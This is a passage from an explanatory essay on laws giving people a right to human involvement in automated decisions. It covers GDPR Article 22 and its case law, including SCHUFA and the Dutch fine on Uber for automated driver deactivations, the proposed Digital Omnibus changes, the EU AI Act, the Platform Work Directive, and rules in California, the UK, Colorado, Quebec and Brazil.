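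Huq and Tasioulas disagree less than they seem to. Huq defends using machines for high-volume predictions with plenty of past data, as in bail or welfare cases, but in 2020 he considered them unsuitable for ethical decisions for the foreseeable future. Tasioulas writes about appeal judges and accepts that the answer may differ between areas of law. The difficult cases involve both prediction and ethical judgement. An official deciding on a disability benefit, for example, may have to predict whether someone could hold a job and also judge what it is reasonable to expect of her.

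### Delay and inconsistency

Human decisions take time, and courts in many countries are already overloaded. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023), a speech by a UK Supreme Court judge, lists speed, lower labour costs and a good audit trail for later review among the benefits of automated decisions.

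People are also inconsistent. In a study of American asylum cases that Tasioulas discusses, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although cases were assigned to them at random. Applicants who were assigned the stricter judge had little reason to value having a human decide their case.

Defenders of human judgement can reply that consistent decisions can still be wrong, since a biased algorithm may refuse the same kind of deserving applicant every time. Tasioulas adds that a judge who departs from a rule for a good reason is not simply being erratic. Both points are fair, but they can't explain a range from 5% to 88%.

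The strength of the objection about delay depends on which right people have. If an agency handles 10,000 claims and a human decision takes three hours, deciding them all by hand takes 30,000 hours. If 5% of claimants ask for a three-hour review, the reviews take 1,500 hours. Review on request is therefore much easier to defend against this objection than a rule that puts a human in every case.

### What people find fair

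Experiments can test whether people feel that humans treat them more fairly, but not what people are entitled to. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how people judge algorithmic decisions. Participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. The style of explanation mattered mainly when they could compare several styles, so a company may not be able to make a decision seem fair by rewording its explanation.

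How fair people think algorithms are can depend on the task. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people about management decisions. Participants considered humans and algorithms about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but thought humans were fairer at hiring and evaluating staff.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret. This supports requiring hearings and interpretable decisions at least as much as it supports requiring human judges.

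The preference for humans can also reverse. *Who Is the Fairest of Them All?* (2020), a Dutch survey by Natali Helberger, Theo Araujo and Claes de Vreese, found that more respondents expected fair decisions from AI than from people. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2021) found that feeling threatened by racial or economic inequality made people more favourable to algorithms. This makes sense, since someone who expects an official to be prejudiced has less to lose by avoiding him. However, most of this research uses imagined decisions, and people who have actually lost a benefit may feel differently.

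### When the machine is more accurate

Suppose tests show that a machine gets 3% of benefit claims wrong and officials get 8% wrong. Banning the machine would cause 500 more mistakes in every 10,000 claims. Flint, Michigan, made a similar choice in 2018 when pressure from residents led it to stop using an effective program for finding defective water pipes. The human method that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

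The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even though they knew the human might make more errors. They were entitled to take that risk for themselves, but a ban on AI judgements would impose it on everyone. Letting people opt out is easier to justify, if they know the error rates before they choose.

Answerability doesn't depend on accuracy, but Tasioulas accepts that better results can outweigh it. It should probably count for more when a court may send someone to prison than when a city issues a parking fine. Accuracy also presupposes a right answer. An agency can check whether it calculated someone's income correctly, but no later event will show whether that person deserved leniency.

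Giving the machine's judgement less weight becomes harder to defend as the machine improves. If a credit score predicts repayment better than the bank's employees do, relying less on the score and more on their general impressions will probably add errors. The bank should still let an employee depart from the score when she knows something the score leaves out, such as that the applicant's employer has gone bankrupt.

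The more accurate machine still gets 300 claims wrong, and its mistakes can be unusually persistent. An applicant may do better with another loan officer if the first misjudges her. Software that gives the same answer to the same data will refuse her again next month, and if several banks buy the same score, they may all refuse her. People therefore need a way to show that even a very accurate system is wrong about them.

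## The European right not to be judged by a machine alone

In the European Union, a company or public body generally may not leave a serious decision about someone entirely to a machine. This rule, in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It restricts "solely automated" decisions, in which no human has a meaningful part. Where the GDPR permits such decisions, the affected person can usually ask for a human to step in. A bank may still use a credit score, but the score can itself count as a solely automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily enough.

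### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a French government plan, known as SAFARI, to link official databases through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978, which barred French courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. People also gained the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

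The EU adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, without the stricter treatment of courts. The European Commission described automation bias well when it explained an earlier draft in 1992. It worried that officials would give a computer's answer too much weight because it looked objective, and would abdicate their responsibility. Yet Article 15 covered only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an official who always agreed with the computer could seem to fall outside it.

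Germany's Federal Court of Justice read the rule this narrowly in January 2014. It held that SCHUFA, the credit agency, could keep its scoring formula secret, and that a score wasn't an automated decision if a person still made the final choice.

| | French law, 1978 | Directive, 1995 | GDPR, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Decisions that assess behaviour from an automated profile | Significant decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of a person | Significant decisions based solely on any automated processing of personal data |
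| Exceptions | None in the article itself | Contracts and laws | Contracts, laws and explicit consent |
| What the person may demand | To know and dispute the information and reasoning | To know the logic and, in some cases, to give her view | To know the logic, obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision |

The GDPR also applies directly in every member state and carries much larger penalties. An authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching Article 22.

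### Five tests and a loan

A lawyer can apply Article 22 as five tests in order. The table shows how they apply to the German woman whose bank refused her a loan because of her SCHUFA score.

| Test | What the law requires | The loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | An act that can affect a person, which may include calculating a score | The bank's refusal, and also the score if the bank draws strongly on it |
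| Is it solely automated? | No meaningful human involvement | SCHUFA's computers produced the score |
| Are its effects serious? | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | She didn't get the loan |
| Does an exception apply? | The decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented | Doubtful for SCHUFA |
| Which safeguards follow? | At least human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest | She can demand them if the contract or consent exception applies |

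Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even to simple software. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a 2019 Finnish case in which the lender Svea Ekonomi used an age limit to exclude credit applicants automatically. Finland's data protection ombudsman applied Article 22 and noted that age alone doesn't show whether someone can or will pay.

The loan passes the third test easily, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. Small decisions that add up are harder to classify. If an app offers a driver one fewer €12 trip on each of 250 working days, she loses €3,000 in a year, though no single missed trip matters much. Mike argues that regulators should consider the combined effect. He distinguishes between not choosing someone for one transaction, which he doesn't regard as significant, and flagging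 or downgrading that person in a way that affects later opportunities.

Article 22 protects only human beings. Fialová (2026), in *Shortcomings in the Exercise of Rights*, criticises this because automated credit checks can also shut a company out of a market. If the same system refuses loans to a baker and to her limited company, Article 22 protects only the baker.

The fourth test is the most difficult for SCHUFA. It had no contract with the applicant, although it could argue that the bank needed the score for its own contract with her. Consent must be free, and an applicant who can't get a loan anywhere without agreeing to a score has little choice. The remaining basis is authorisation by law. Germany had a statutory provision on scoring, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR and left the German court to decide.

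A bank that automates its own lending has a better claim to the contract exception, but the automation must be "necessary", which is a strict standard. Guidelines from 2017 by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, say that automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. A bank with two loan officers and 40 applications a day would struggle to meet this test. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job has a stronger case.

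If a national law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards. All three exceptions are also much narrower when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

### A ban or a right to invoke

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 bans solely automated decisions or only lets people object to them. Suppose a bank automatically refuses 10,000 applicants, none of the exceptions applies, and 200 of the applicants object. If the article only gives people a right to object, the bank owes those 200 a human decision and the other 9,800 refusals stand. If it is a ban, all 10,000 refusals were unlawful.

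The text gives some support to the weaker reading. It describes a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, and it appears in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. By contrast, the GDPR explicitly prohibits the use of sensitive data. Mike cites Luca Tosoni, and Florent Thouvenin and colleagues, as defenders of the weaker reading, which was the minority view.

The exceptions suggest that the rule bans these decisions by default, rather than only letting people object to them. A company would hardly need explicit consent for an automated decision if it could make one about anybody who hadn't objected. The right to human intervention would also add little for someone who could already refuse to let a machine decide. Relying on objections would also cause a practical problem, because people who don't know that a machine judged them can't object, and those least able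 to complain would get the least protection.

In December 2023, in the SCHUFA case, the CJEU adopted the stronger reading of Article 22, that it is a prohibition in principle and can be breached even if nobody invokes it. A company must therefore have an exception before it switches the system on. But enforcement still tends to start with a complaint, so a company may break the rule for years if nobody notices.

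### When a score is the decision

The CJEU's best-known holding in the same case is that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court read "decision" broadly, partly so that the credit agency and the bank couldn't each leave the applicant's questions for the other to answer.

This reverses Germany's 2014 position, under which the score fell outside the rule as long as a person at the bank was involved. It also makes it pointless to split a decision into two stages to avoid Article 22.

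The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a bank has to rely on the score. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, while another reads their accounts and refuses 55. The first surely draws strongly on the score, but the second may not. The agency's legal duties then depend on how banks use its scores, which it may not know. It could ask banks about this in its contracts, or treat every score as a decision, which would be safer for the agency and better for applicants.

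Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this reasoning to a program that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how far the employment service's advisers relied on the estimate. Such a case depends on evidence of how an office ordinarily works, which an outsider can seldom get. Fialová warns that some preparatory automated steps still determine the outcome but fall outside the special rules.

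### Explaining the logic

The GDPR's preamble lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards, but Article 22 does not. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Some scholars thought general information about a system would satisfy this, while others argued that people must be able to understand their own results.

The CJEU ruled in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator in Austria turned a customer down after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which sided with her, and a federal court confirmed that Dun & Bradstreet had told her too little about the assessment. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision, but it refused because it thought the company had already done enough. She challenged the refusal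 in court, and the Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to give a woman a concise explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would meet this requirement. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

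Such a comparison is often more useful than a formula. "With €200 more income a month, you would have passed" gives an applicant something to check and perhaps change. But a company can choose an unhelpful comparison, for example by telling a 25-year-old that she would have passed at 40. The explanation should at least cover the factors that mattered most in the applicant's case.

The company also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that it must then show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person gets to see. A national law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. In the SCHUFA judgment of 2023, the CJEU decided only whether a score was an automated decision, although Mike reads it as having already rejected the trade-secret defence. An applicant should therefore cite the 2025 ruling. Even then, she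 may receive too little to find out whether the system is biased, because the court can let the company withhold part of the method.

Sweden's authority had set a similar standard in 2022, when it fined the payments company Klarna over its automated credit decisions. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data the company used, such as contact and financial information. According to Mike, the authority held that Klarna also had to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. With that information, a customer can avoid making an application that is certain to fail, instead of learning the reason only after she is refused.

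### What counts as meaningful human involvement

A company can avoid Article 22 by involving a human, but the 2017 guidelines say that a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, has endorsed the guidelines.

Mike compares several cases in which a company or university said its staff made the final decision. In Portugal in 2021, a university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored the likelihood of cheating. Professors would decide whether to investigate. The data protection authority wasn't satisfied, because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and no criteria for departing from them, and would probably confirm the system's results in most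 cases.

Spain's authority reached the opposite result for Caixabank in the same year. Article 22 didn't apply because employees used profiles of the bank's customers but made credit and pricing decisions with their own judgement. The bank still had to pay €6 million, because it had not told customers enough about the profiling and had relied on invalid consent.

In 2022 the Spanish authority also found no breach by the dating app Grindr, whose staff looked at automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts. Mike reasonably doubts that this reasoning is sufficient after SCHUFA. A moderator who has to review 2,000 flagged posts in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Her employer can truthfully say that a human looked at every post, but this doesn't show that she could have reached a different conclusion.

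The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the question in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said a specialist team had made those decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges didn't accept it, because Uber hadn't shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic or explained what qualifications and knowledge they had, and because the drivers had had no chance to give their side.

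The court also ordered Uber to explain the automated systems that matched drivers with passengers and set fares. Ola had to disclose information about its fraud scores and the earnings profiles it used to allocate work. Both companies had invoked trade secrecy, but the court did not accept this as grounds for a general refusal. Uber did not fully carry out the ruling, and in October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

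These rulings rightly put the burden of proof on the company, because a driver can't know what happened in an office in another country, while the company can produce logs, instructions and staff records. In a 2025 article that Mike cites, the legal scholar Claudio Sarra goes further. He would treat a decision as solely automated unless the company shows that a human intervened in that case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a careful reviewer who agrees with the machine's decision doesn't alter the outcome. It is more sensible to require proof that the reviewer considered the case and could have decided otherwise.

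A reviewer can pass this legal test without improving the results, because Article 22 requires the reviewer to have real power but not good judgement. The bail judges who did worse than an algorithm had full authority and plenty of information, so their decisions would count as human.

If a bank involves a competent employee in every refusal, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses her right under Article 22 to contest it. The decision may be better, but if it is still wrong, she is in a weaker position to challenge it than someone lawfully refused by a machine alone under the contract exception. Other rules still apply, as they did to Caixabank, but they mostly concern information and accuracy. The EU's AI Act and its Platform Work Directive fill some of this gap.

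### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because software had shut drivers out of their accounts. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The case started in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The organisation extended the complaint in 2021. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in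 July 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU. The three fines total about €1.125 billion.

The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions. The effects were significant because deactivated drivers could no longer earn money through Uber. The authority concluded that Uber had violated the ban in Article 22 and had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that there were 171 complainants and that Uber has since stopped the violations.

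Uber rejects the findings and has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and denied ever automating permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

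The dispute about permanent deactivations is factual, and Uber's records should help to settle it. The other defences look weaker. A driver's chance to complain afterwards doesn't make the original suspension less automated. It is one of the safeguards a company must provide when an exception applies, so the company still needs an exception. A brief suspension can also be serious for a driver who needs that week's fares to pay the rent, although a court could reasonably treat an hour's suspension differently from a week's.

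The figure of 126 covers a single year and excludes everyone whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The objection still has some merit, because the authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the amount therefore depends heavily on the company's size. Using turnover makes sense as a deterrent, since a fine based on a few hundred drivers' lost income would hardly affect Uber. But the appeal judges may still think the fine is too high, and Sterling notes that such fines are often reduced or overturned after years of appeals.

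Because the authority found no human involvement, its decision doesn't help much with borderline cases. A company that employs a hurried reviewer will learn more from the Amsterdam rulings of 2023. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action, six years after the first complaint.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

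In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Commission wanted it to state instead that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It also wanted to relax the meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception.

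Changing the right to a permission, from "forbidden unless" to "allowed only if", leaves the same decisions lawful when the conditions are the same. But judges usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might become more generous to companies if the law began by allowing automation.

The change to "necessary" would make more difference. At present, a bank has trouble claiming that it needs a machine to decide loan applications if its staff could easily decide them. Under the Commission's proposal, it could automate the decisions even if a human could make them.

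Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were more cautious about the first change than the second. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed an early draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it seemed to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again describes the article as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, except under specific conditions. But its preamble keeps the Commission's point that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make it. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), has the same substance.

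The June preamble adds that if several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive. This applies only to the choice between automated methods. A bank would have to prefer a score based on income to an equally good one based on someone's browsing history, but it wouldn't have to consider whether an employee could do the job instead. A preamble doesn't bind courts as an article does, but they use it to interpret unclear words such as "necessary".

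The case for the relaxation is reasonable, because the applicant would keep her right to human intervention and a bank that reviews only disputed decisions can spend more time on each. But she would have to learn that a machine had decided, know that she could object, and then object. Under the present rule, every applicant at the bank with two loan officers and 40 applications a day may get a human decision without asking. If the EU adopts the change, it should at least require companies to state in the refusal itself that the decision was automated and that the applicant has a right to review.

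The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"; Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first. The argument was mostly about cookies, the definition of personal data and the use of such data to train AI, and automated decisions got much less attention.

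The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they opposed a narrower definition of personal data, and that the governments then rejected it too. The definition also matters for Article 22, because the GDPR covers only personal data. Under a narrower definition, a company that analyses records without names might argue that it isn't processing personal data, even if someone else later connects the result to a person.

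The privacy group noyb objects that the Commission fast-tracked the package without assessing its effects on fundamental rights. The group is mainly concerned with AI training, but its objection applies equally to Article 22. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many decisions now made by people would be made by machines if "necessary" became easier to satisfy.

In June, the European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament had not yet adopted a position when *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) covered the Council's text on 25 October. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt one in February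 2027, after which it can negotiate a final version with the Council.

Until a new law takes effect, the current Article 22 applies. Data protection authorities plan an action on recruitment in 2027, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what the article covers. A rejected candidate usually can't tell whether anyone read her application, so an inspection may find violations that no candidate would have known to report.

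## Newer laws on human review

A company can usually avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a capable employee a real part in the decision, and the affected person then loses the article's safeguards. Newer laws cover more of the decisions that machines and people make together. They put duties on whoever builds or uses the system, reserve certain decisions for a human, let people ask for a review afterwards, or let them opt out. Many combine two or more of these methods.

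### Duties on whoever builds or uses a system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 resembles a product safety law. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide whom to dismiss. Under Article 14, such a system's builder must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

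Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system.

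None of this guarantees that a human will consider any particular person's case. An employer could appoint one well-trained overseer for a system that rejects 2,000 job applications a day. She might have a stop button and the authority to reverse any result, but have time to read only 30 of the applications. She would still be on the loop, and Article 14 doesn't normally require more.

Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer uses the output of most kinds of high-risk system to make a decision with serious effects, and she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but she can't use Article 86 to demand a review or a new decision. If the explanation reveals a mistake, she has to use another law, such as employment law, to have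 it corrected.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments postponing them on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a European leasing association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

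It is less clear when the right to an explanation begins. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 14 and 26 are in those sections, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rule that determines which systems are "high-risk" is also postponed. An employer could therefore argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and that it owes nobody an explanation before December 2027, though a dismissed worker risks little by asking for one.

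South Korea chose a similar method. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to arrange human supervision of "high-impact" AI.

### Decisions reserved for a human

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Parekh and Bell point out in *EU Platform Work Directive* that this definition covers businesses such as freelancer websites, as well as delivery and ride-hailing. The directive applies to work in the EU wherever the company is based.

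Under Article 10 of the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account or contract, or any other decision that harms them as much. The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees. It has no exception for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract, so a platform can't avoid it by adding a clause to its terms of service. A platform that wants to be able to suspend a driver accused of assault at 3 a.m. without waiting until morning needs staff on duty overnight.

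Software may still assign jobs and calculate pay. But Article 11 lets a worker ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and discuss the decision with a contact person. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension or dismissal by the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate the worker.

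*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These results suggest that the timing of human involvement matters. A review after deactivation restores the account but not necessarily the lost income. Some of these workers could have avoided the interruption if a person had checked the facts and made the decision beforehand.

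### The directive after its deadline

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ("Only four countries met the deadline"), which summarises a report in EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had carried out parts of the directive. In the original report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, Stawiska (2026) writes that unions have warned that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

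The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published even a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had pressed the government for one. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat also suggested requiring platforms to employ food couriers directly instead of using subcontractors. Direct employment could also help with human review, because a courier who formally works for a subcontractor may struggle to find out who dismissed her.

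Germany also has a gap to fill in worker representation. The directive expects platforms to involve workers' representatives when they evaluate their automated systems, which they must do at least every two years. In Germany this would usually be the works council, but Parekh and Bell cite a January 2026 Federal Labour Court ruling that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own.

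These delays leave workers without new rights. Unlike the GDPR, a directive generally can't be used against a private company until national law includes it. A courier in Tallinn can rely on Estonia's new law, while one in Berlin must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and ordinary employment law. German judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't impose a two-week deadline for reviews. The European Commission can take late governments to court. Simet and Bacciarelli note that in 2025 the CJEU fined Germany €34 million for adopting whistleblower rules late. On this directive's deadline day, the Commission only urged governments to act quickly, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

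### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947 will bar employers in any industry from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. These rules, published in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), take effect on 1 July 2027. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a similar one, SB 7, which Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) describes as its forerunner.

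The weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, as well as with personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Suppose software reports that a courier was late 14 times, based on timestamps. A manager who looks at the same timestamps will count 14 late deliveries, even if a faulty clock recorded them all.

The sponsor's original bill went further, requiring "independent verification", according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version with independent corroboration that also covered deactivation, the closing of a worker's account. The final text omits the word "independent" and mentions "deactivation" only in a clause about the burden of proof.

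That clause is the law's best feature. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employee could hardly prove how a manager weighed the system's score. But the penalty is only $500 per violation, though a court can add punitive damages. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that dismissed 200 people without checking would face a $100,000 penalty, which may be less than the cost of checking properly.

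### Review on request

Britain has moved from restricting solely automated decisions to allowing most of them and letting people contest them afterwards. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, replaced the old Article 22. A lender that automatically refuses applicants can now rely on one of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, instead of having to fit one of the old article's exceptions, such as explicit consent. Under Article 22C, it must also tell people about the decisions, let them put their case, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result.

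Article 22B keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. An employer that provided the safeguards could let software dismiss people for poor sales figures, but usually not for a pattern of illness.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to exclude rubber-stamping, or to count a quick glance as meaningful.

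As with any review on request, the lender's staff can concentrate on disputed refusals, but applicants who don't object get no second look.

Colorado also relies on review after a decision. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower law. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

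The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits if a system "materially influences" them, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must describe the system's part in it. The person can then have false data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review".

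Colorado's law defines human review in unusual detail. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the output, including its limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's answer. But the company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define. A company might argue that a half-hour review is unreasonable for a small loan, but this would be harder to argue for a decision about someone's job.

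Enforcement may be limited. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights, and usually must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the law's first fiscal year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Quebec and Brazil offer weaker forms of review. Since September 2023, a company in Quebec that makes a fully automated decision about someone must tell that person so. If the person asks, the company must explain the main factors and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision. The law doesn't require that employee to reach a new decision. Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally provided for review by a natural person, but amendments removed those words before the law took effect, so a Brazilian bank can use a second program to review the first one's decision.

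### An official's duty to inquire

British public bodies have a further duty that applies whether or not a decision was solely automated. In a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a minister must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty, and it applies to other public officials too.

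Suppose a program reports that a housing applicant has £30,000 in undeclared savings, but the applicant's bank statements show £300. If the housing officer refuses the application without finding out where the £30,000 figure came from, a court could quash the refusal. Saying that she made the decision personally wouldn't help the officer, because her duty is to inform herself adequately. An official also may not treat a program's advice as binding when Parliament gave her the discretion.

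In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied a related equality duty to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but they held that this didn't relieve the police of their own duty.

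The duty to inquire leaves officials largely free to decide how much to investigate, and courts intervene only if that choice was unreasonable. An officer who checks only one of two registers may well have done enough. The duty also doesn't bind private companies, so it doesn't help a refused borrower or a dismissed courier. Where it applies, though, it protects people in the cases that the data protection rules miss, when a human official made the decision but relied on the machine without asking questions.

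### Opting out

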